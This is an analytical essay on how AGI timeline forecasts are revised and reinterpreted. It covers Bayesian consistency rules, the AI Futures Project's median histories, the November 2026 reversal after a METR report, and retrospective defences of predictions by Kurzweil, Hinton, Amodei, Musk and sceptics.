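A forecaster who hasn't bet can publish a new date at any time, while Brundage can't change the terms of his bet with Marcus. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to the end of 2030. By November 2026, he and his colleagues had moved most of the way back. Knowing how much a sensible forecast should move helps readers tell whether such changes reflect learning or only a change of mood.

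### How much a consistent forecast should move

A consistent forecaster's probability for a claim with a fixed deadline, such as "AGI will exist by the end of 2030", will rise and fall, but the forecaster can't know the direction in advance. Someone who says 40% today and expects to say 60% next year already has a reason to say more than 40%. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and *Divisible Updating* lists the property among those of beliefs revised by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

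Suppose someone gives the claim a 30% chance and is waiting for a report on whether AI is speeding up its own development. They think the report has a 25% chance of finding a large speedup, which would raise their forecast to 60%. Any other finding must lower it to 20%, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Planning to revise upwards after one result and stay at 30% after the other would be inconsistent.

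Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add a rule about the size of revisions. They measure movement by the square of each change in probability. A natural measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If a forecast moves from p₀ to p₁, and p₀ is the average of the possible values of p₁, then

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

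where E means the expected value. The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 50% and will eventually know the answer should therefore expect a total movement of 0.25.

A single jump from 50% to 100% gives a squared change of 0.25. The path 50%, 90%, 10%, 90%, 100% gives a total of 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.45, almost six times as much. The rule concerns averages, so a consistent forecaster can have a path like this, but a total of 1.45 or more can happen at most 17% of the time (0.25 / 1.45).

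Very smooth revisions are suspicious too. Someone who goes from 50% to 100% in ten five-point steps has a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of only 0.025. If every step is five points, a consistent forecaster must think a rise and a fall equally likely, so ten rises in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. The forecaster more likely had strong evidence early and was slow to use it.

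*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

AI in 2025 may offer an example of each. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that the public saw GPT-5 as a massive flop, although it was exactly on the existing trend. That trend had become two to three times as steep in September 2024, according to an index that combines 40 benchmarks. Yet capable coding agents surprised most people in December 2025, including Wiblin, as he admits.

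### Why a median date can keep moving

These rules apply to the probability of a fixed event, not to median dates. Suppose a milestone has a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, so its median date is ten years away. A forecaster who knows this will give a median of 2030 in 2020 and, if the milestone hasn't arrived by 2025, will change it to 2035. "Ten years away" is the correct answer both times, even though repeating it can sound like an excuse.

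The probability of arrival by 2030 starts at 50%, and its expected value in 2025 is still 50%, as it should be. There is a 29% chance that the milestone arrives by 2025, which would raise the probability to 100%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the probability falls to 29%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29%, or about 50%.

A forecaster's median date can also get later much faster than time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to be close, with a 50% chance of arriving each year, or distant, with a 2% chance each year. The median is just under four years away. If four years pass without the milestone, the forecaster should be 94% sure that it is distant, and the median is then another 31 years away. The forecaster followed Bayes' rule exactly, even though a critic would see a forecast that slipped by three decades.

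To judge a revision fairly, a reader has to convert the old and new forecasts into probabilities for the same event by the same date.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

The AI Futures Project has published the history of two of its members' medians, which makes them the best-documented revisions in AI forecasting. The last row of each table below comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's record is:

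| Date of forecast | Median | Milestone | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Human-machine parity | First record, a guess from 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | High-level machine intelligence | None listed; a guess from 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" | None listed |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Not specified | None listed |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | None listed, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
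| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| November 2025 | 2030 | AGI | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | None listed |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Faster progress in coding agents |

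Kokotajlo's two largest changes, each of about twenty years, have no recorded reason. OpenAI published GPT-3 between his two forecasts of 2020, which may explain some of the second change. But the milestone also changed, and a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome, could come before or after machines can do every job. The earlier date of 2050 is also a guess from a single probability, so nobody can say how much he really changed his mind that year.

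The group now uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, his co-author, has the following record:

| Date of forecast | Median | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | First record; he thought people in AI were biased toward early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
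| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's earlier date |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model, which he adjusted to later dates |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Errors in the model, and a study in which AI slowed programmers down |
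| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding agents |

Lifland is unusually candid about his reasons. He admits that he had forgotten why he moved a date by twelve years, and that he had moved partly because of the people he spent time with.

Kokotajlo made eleven moves, counting two more in August and November 2026 that were both to earlier dates, and the moves changed direction only twice. Eleven coin tosses would switch between heads and tails two times or fewer about one time in 18. This hints that he absorbs evidence slowly, a little with each revision. The hint is weak, because a median tends to move later while a milestone hasn't arrived, and some of his moves in late 2025 were only a few months.

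The size of the moves is less suspicious. From late 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose this fell to 20% by January 2026 and returned to 50% in November. The movement would be 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and he would end up as uncertain as he began. On average, that much movement should leave a forecaster more certain, but one forecaster's record on one question is far too little evidence to show inconsistency.

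### How newspapers misread the January 2026 dates

In January 2026, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo had moved his date about two and a half years later than his April 2025 median, but several newspapers measured the delay from 2027, the group's old modal year. Four of them also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the group's website, which came from Lifland's settings. Lifland's median was four years later than Kokotajlo's. A reader who took 2027 as Kokotajlo's old date and Lifland's 2035 as his new one would have inferred a delay of about eight years.

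Another complication was that the website's dates showed the model's result with every input at its median value, which can differ from the median of the model's results. Suppose progress to AGI has two independent stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. The median for each stage is one year, so median inputs give a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages are short. There is a 48% chance that the total is seven years and a 16% chance that it is twelve, so the median total is seven years.

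The same arithmetic can make a scenario too fast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending. If they chose the most likely event at each step, the two stages in the example would last one year each, for a total of two years, even though the most likely total is seven.

The title *AI 2027* is partly responsible for the confusion, because it names a single year and the introduction calls the scenario the writers' "best guess". They did not add a note saying that their medians were later than 2027 until November 2025, seven months after publication. The original text did mention their uncertainty several times, though, and a title cannot convey a full probability distribution. Journalists writing about possible human extinction should also have checked whose forecast they were quoting.

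The group has taken the same risk again. Its November 2026 post has the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although the post gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), had a more cautious headline, which said that a superhuman AI researcher "may" arrive next year. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, critics who quote the group's subtitle will have a better case than the newspapers had in January.

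### The reversal of November 2026

In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder as November 2027 and Lifland's as January 2030. The group also forecasts a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave this milestone a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that it would probably happen in 2027.

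Their main reason was a METR report published on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), 凤凰网 reports. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The comparison period began in March 2024, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

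METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI's share of the extra 0.9 in speed would then be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Added to the baseline of 1, this matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use for progress with AI's help, which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The result depends heavily on these inputs. If AI caused half the acceleration, the figure would be 1.45. If AI's share were still 80% but the overall speed were only 1.3, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, it would be 1.24.

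Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The surprise concerned a part of the forecast that the group had revised a year earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The new evidence suggested this revision had gone too far.

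A surprising measurement can mean that either the forecast or the measurement was wrong. Suppose a report would give a figure this high 60% of the time if the true figure were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. A forecaster who initially saw a 4% chance that the true figure was at least 1.7 should then raise that chance to only 20%. Going higher can be sensible if the forecaster decides that the old model was poor, but that decision needs its own evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusion.

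They also kept only the model runs that matched METR's figure. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This date relies on the model in conditions that had a very low probability in the model. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and are easier to trust, though most also use reports from Anthropic or its staff.

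The implied revision is large. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, so he probably gave the harder milestone around a 15% chance by the end of 2027. To move from 15% to 50%, he needs evidence that is almost six times as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't. A consistent forecaster who starts at 15% will ever reach 50% no more than 30% of the time.

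Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the evidence is so strong. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but later changed his mind. METR said that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain much of the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments as a cause. In one model, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Companies also have good reason to give researchers more computing power as AI makes those researchers more productive.

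Tadepalli also distrusts reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which by his calculation imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out whatever speedup GPT-5.2 already provided, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher.

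He calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", and that month's evidence did support both earlier and later dates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at 80% success, and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant gap would matter little for the speed of progress, but Naam reports that the gap is growing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts a similar gap at a factor of two or three and does not find that it is growing quickly. Forecasters who moved their dates earlier because of METR's report should at least explain why they didn't move them part of the way back in response to Naam's figures.

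In August 2026, the group also decided that its dates would assume AI progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group had previously been unclear about this, and some members were already making that assumption. Removing possible delays can only make a date earlier, so part of the change since January may come from the new assumption. Under this assumption, nobody can score the forecast if companies or governments deliberately slow AI down.

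### What the Metaculus medians show

On Metaculus, the median date for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and June 2026, then earlier. The median for general AI moved earlier during 2026. The medians for its two questions on general AI, which have very different criteria, were:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | — |
| End of August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | — |
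| Early 2026 | February 2028 | July 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The early 2026 figures come from *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), and the others from the site itself.

The passage of time, without any growth in doubt, can explain the whole move to later dates on Anthony's weakly general question. In August 2025, the forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If each quarter of the probability is spread evenly over its range, about a third of the total had passed by June 2026 without the question resolving. Rescaling the rest to 100% gives a new median of about May 2029. The actual Metaculus median that month was June 2028, which is fourteen months later than the August 2025 median but almost a year earlier than the rescaled one, so the forecasters had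 become more optimistic about AI.

The passage of time can't explain the changes after June. By late October, the Metaculus median had moved almost ten months earlier for weakly general AI and more than two years earlier for general AI. Between those dates, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and many other open mathematics problems. These results are strong evidence about AI's abilities in general, but weaker evidence about when somebody will run the tests in the questions' criteria. The group of participants also changes over time, so even a large move in the median doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

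### The LEAP panel and Dwarkesh Patel

LEAP avoids this problem by comparing the same people's answers. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. On the question's scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

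The changes were modest and went both ways. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. If the whole panel had followed the public mood, fewer people would probably have moved down that far.

The institute's post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers to an earlier question about AI's impact, but the panel's AGI dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, had no earlier version to compare them with. The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An overall probability of 50% therefore requires a conditional probability of 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is roughly 2057.

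Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a much larger change in November 2026 and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. He explained the change on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, citing AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

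In 2025, Patel's interviews helped spread the view that AI couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as people do at work. Solving mathematics problems doesn't directly address that view, since a model can prove a theorem without learning on the job. But it is evidence that AI could automate AI research, if that research is more like mathematics than like running an office. So Patel's new date is easier to defend for automated AI research than for AI that matches the best experts in every field.

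### Telling learning from following the crowd

Many forecasters revised their dates in the same direction at the same time. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) charts people who have made at least two AGI forecasts. Most moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 only Benjamin Todd did, and between January and April 2026 everyone who revised moved to an earlier date. The chart uses generous definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts to four dates, so it supports only the general pattern.

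Forecasters can move their dates together without copying one another, because they all see the same new models. But they also influence one another. Kokotajlo moved his date after Lifland's argument in February 2025 and again after talking to Greenblatt in August. In 2026, he chose a slower growth rate for AI's usefulness to programmers partly out of respect for both men's judgement. Their three forecasts therefore provide less evidence than three independent ones would.

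Forecasters who revise in response to each other risk counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a forecaster at 20% reads a report that should double the odds, which gives 33%. Three colleagues revise their forecasts after reading the same report. If the forecaster treats each colleague's revision as new evidence and doubles the odds each time, the forecast reaches 80%. The creator of the chart comes close to this mistake by treating other people's revisions as a reason to revise immediately. Those revisions are useful evidence only if the other forecasters know something that the creator doesn't. Forecasters can reduce the problem by writing down a new estimate before they read anyone else's.

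A revision is more convincing when the forecaster said beforehand what would cause it, because readers can then check both the standard and the result. Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. AI fell well short of that. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the measured task length was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but not dramatically so.

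It also helps if the forecaster identifies which earlier number was wrong. Redwood Research reports that when results were easy to check, AI could complete software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's, rather than the expected four times. Lifland's 2022 revision, made after he had underestimated two benchmarks, also meets this standard, but his mid-2024 revision doesn't, since he attributes it partly to spending time with people who expected earlier dates.

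Mowshowitz thinks many people who moved their dates in November 2026 were correcting for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, though he worries that some overcorrected. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If he is right that these forecasters revised late, they deserve less credit for the timing, but their new dates may still be better than the old ones.

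The outcome will help people judge a revision, because they can score it against the forecast it replaced. If Lifland went from 15% to 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and none arrives, his old forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02 and his new one 0.25. If one does arrive, the scores will be 0.72 and 0.25.

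## How predictions are reinterpreted after the fact

Forecasters can change a predicted date until it arrives. Afterwards they can only change what the prediction meant. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people do this, collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists seven defences that experts gave when events went against them. Applied to AI, they might sound like this:

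| Defence | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast never held | "I assumed nobody would restrict chip sales." |
| Something outside the subject intervened | "A war held up the data centres." |
| It nearly happened | "We were one breakthrough away." |
| Only the timing was off | "It's coming, just a few years late." |
| Nobody can predict this subject | "Technology is too chaotic." |
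| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn people too early than too late." |
| Unlikely things happen | "I only said 80%." |

Any of these defences may be true. Someone who says an event is 80% likely should be wrong one time in five. Tetlock was suspicious because experts who had been wrong often said they had nearly been right, while those who had been right rarely said they had nearly been wrong.

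People who expected a machine to fail can instead deny that its success meant anything, a habit known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, describes how critics replied whenever a program did something new that this wasn't really thinking. The best-known summary of the effect is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Larry Tesler, the computer scientist usually credited with it, said he was misquoted and that his remark was about intelligence, not AI.

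The AI effect is sometimes justified. Deep Blue mastered chess without anything like general intelligence, so it was reasonable to give chess less weight as a test of intelligence. But a critic who had cited chess as proof of what machines lacked should admit to having changed the test.

Three questions help to tell a clarification from an excuse:

- Was the reading on record before anyone knew the result?
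- Would the forecaster have used it if the result had gone the other way?
- Does it leave anything that could have counted as a miss?

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct" (127 in total, or 86%), 17 partially correct and three wrong. Nine months earlier, he had counted only 108 predictions and rated 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

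For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In a group of nine volunteers, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% and 57%.

Kurzweil's figure is 44 points higher than the nine volunteers'. His allowance for lateness explains only eight of those points, because he rated 12 predictions "essentially correct". Armstrong counted 25 more predictions than Kurzweil did, which might explain another 11 points. If Kurzweil had marked all 25 wrong, his 115 entirely correct predictions would make up 67% of the 172. The other 25 points or so probably come from disagreement about what the predictions meant or what the world was like in 2009.

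Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions generously when he scored them. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. He also defended a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by pointing out that he hadn't said such displays would be common.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie found a reading that fails the third question. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" into clothing and the environment by 2010. If smartphones count as this disappearance, the prediction could hardly have failed, because people had been carrying BlackBerrys since 2002.

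Kurzweil does have fair complaints. One critic cited three of his hits and five supposed misses and ignored nearly all the rest. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not have known which technologies existed in 2009. Armstrong considers even 30% accuracy far better than chance for predictions this specific, but nobody has worked out what chance would be, and some of the predictions were easy, such as the one that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Kurzweil also made predictions that people could grade, unlike John Naisbitt, whose predictions Luu found too vague to score in a review of several futurists.

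Kurzweil argues best when he defends predictions that come true late. He says his critics claim he is off by decades or centuries, not by a few years. If a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, he accepts that he will lose his bet with Mitchell Kapor, but he will still consider his vision "essentially correct". He stated this view nineteen years before the deadline, and it is a reasonable reply to someone who expects no computer to pass the test for a century.

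An error of a few years can be large when a technology improves quickly. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009, and IBM expected to have one running in 2012. In late 2010, the fastest machine in the world had about an eighth of that speed, so the same error can be described as three years or as a factor of about eight.

His predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers judged 105 of them, 24% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 65% were "false" or "weakly false". Some readers suggested that he gets the facts right but ten years too early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. The first idea implies that most of the 2019 predictions will be true in 2029, and the second that they will be true in 2039. Those results would only weakly support either idea, because most of the predictions concern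 technologies that stay once they have arrived, so the score is unlikely to fall over time.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and added, "It might be 10 years". The New Republic quotes that addition, but many retellings omit it.

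The remark combines a forecast about ability with advice. The AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. These figures show that the advice was bad, but not whether the forecast was wrong, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if software read scans better than people did.

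In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His 2016 remark didn't include the restriction to image analysis. He had also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, which is a statement about their jobs. If hospitals had stopped hiring radiologists by 2021, he probably wouldn't have said that he had meant only image analysis.

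The narrower reading may still be an honest account of what Hinton was thinking. He has explained that his idea of a radiologist's job came from a former student who did nothing but interpret scans. If he thought of the job that way, "better at reading images" and "better than radiologists" meant the same thing to him. But his advice depended on that idea of the job, which was wrong.

Others at the time distinguished the task from the job. The economist Joshua Gans heard the talk and found it compelling, but *Prediction Machines*, the book he later co-wrote, listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

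On a forum page called *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a reader used Hinton's ten-year remark to set a test in advance. The test was whether deep learning would be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained physician. That month has passed, and nobody seems to have shown that it can. Another reader had replied that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, which are much harder to automate. Testing the narrower claim about reading scans would require comparing AI with radiologists on the same scans.

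Calling the remark a warning does not help much either. The radiologist who wrote the New Republic article eight years after the talk knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. When the article appeared, the country had its largest shortage of radiologists ever.

### Amodei on 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

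By October, Amodei was telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei answered, "on many teams". In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt disputed even that. He concluded from public statements and private conversations that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, meaning lines added to code that other employees use or that the company may deploy.

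The only estimate from that autumn of how much of all code was written by AI is poor. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave the prediction an F and estimated the AI-written share at about 40%, or 20% to 25% of code in production. The evidence for Anthropic's own code is now better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and explains that the figure of 90% or more given by the company's leaders includes scripts and experimental code.

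| Reading of "the code" | Autumn 2025 | 2026 | When it reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Perhaps 40% | No good figure | No sign that it has |
| Anthropic's code, including throwaway scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% | 90% or more | Near the deadline or some months later |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% | More than 80% in May | Not shown by May 2026 |
| Anthropic's engineering work | Unknown | At most about 75% | It hasn't |

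The 75% figure rests on the generous assumption that AI does its share of the work instantly and the rest takes people as long as before. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work, people's output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*), so a share of 90% would multiply it by ten. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain this spring, which corresponds to a share of 75%, but the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

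Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. METR (2026) suggests that AI's code may be more than twice as wordy as a person's. Some of it may also be low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If engineers still write 100 lines and AI adds 900 low-stakes lines, AI writes 90% of the code, but the total output is worth only 1.45 to 2.8 times as much as before.

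The best argument for reading the prediction as about Anthropic is that Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding", so he was speaking from his company's experience. But he went on to describe "the world", and he limited the claim to Anthropic only when the deadline was near. If AI had written 90% of the code everywhere except at Anthropic, he would surely have counted that as a success. Greenblatt adopted the narrower reading out of charity and still judged the prediction false. He expected it to come true, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. That estimate seems about right given the figure for May, the fourteenth month, particularly since Anthropic considers its count conservative.

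Amodei had a stronger case about jobs, because critics who counted layoffs were testing a prediction he hadn't made. He complained in September 2025 that people thought he had been wrong because "we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In the original interview, he had said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that he has since argued that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code may need just as many engineers, or more.

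For some individuals, even the prediction that AI would write "essentially all" code came true early. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late January Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has given dates for AI that surpasses people at least four times:

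| When he spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Within five years |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 |

Two of these dates have passed. The milestone varies between statements, so the dates don't form a simple series. The date Musk gave in 2022 was later than the one he gave before it. He could also point out that in 2024 he said only "probably".

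Deep Blue could already beat the best human at chess in 1997, so his 2024 prediction was new only if "smarter" meant better across most fields. Nobody has shown that AI reached that level in 2025. A more ambitious defence would be that he was right but about a year early, because AI now outdoes the best people in parts of mathematics. That defence counts being better at one thing as enough, and by that standard AI was already smarter than any human in 1997.

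Musk said AI would be smarter than any human "no later than" the end of 2027, which leaves much less room for reinterpretation than "probably" does. If it isn't, he will have missed a deadline he stated without a hedge.

### What sceptics said AI would not do

Sceptics reinterpret their words too, sometimes with good reason. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI among its five cases. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him, and AI researchers treated the game as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones would do.

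Dreyfus wrote the sentence in the present tense, so his reading of it was on record before the game. His opponents had some reason to read it as a prediction, because he was arguing that the field's methods were close to their limits. He later published a book called *What Computers Can't Do*.

Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Many people now quote the title as a failed prediction. Marcus answers that he meant larger models would remain unreliable and untruthful, and the essay does discuss those faults. But it set no date or error rate, so he can say his prediction still holds as long as models sometimes make things up.

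Marcus's July 2025 dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast of an AI breakthrough in mathematics as "pure fantasy" is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. A defender could fairly point out that the new systems often combine language models with tools such as proof checkers, and that Marcus had long argued for joining neural networks to symbolic methods. That supports his theory about how AI would succeed, but it doesn't justify his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast, which was about whether AI would succeed. Marcus has conceded at other times, as he did over Scott Alexander's bet on image models.

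Rodney Brooks left himself less room for reinterpretation by publishing a list of predictions on 1 January 2018 in three fixed forms: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, and "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. Each year he adds dated comments and colours in the predictions that events have settled. The "no earlier than" form is weak because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2025 counts as correct once 2025 arrives without it, even if the event is still fifty years away. A long list of these will make almost any cautious person look accurate, so it also matters how close the dates were to the events.

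### Whether AGI has already arrived

Four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in Nature that current language models are already AGI. As Johnson explains, they describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold-level olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the lower two levels, and that we require no more than that to consider a person generally intelligent.

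They reply to several objections by comparing AI with people. To the objection that models state falsehoods, they answer that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they answer that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser. They think companies that demand perfect reliability or instant learning are measuring profitability. They also suspect that many people resist the conclusion because it threatens human uniqueness, which would make the resistance an example of the AI effect.

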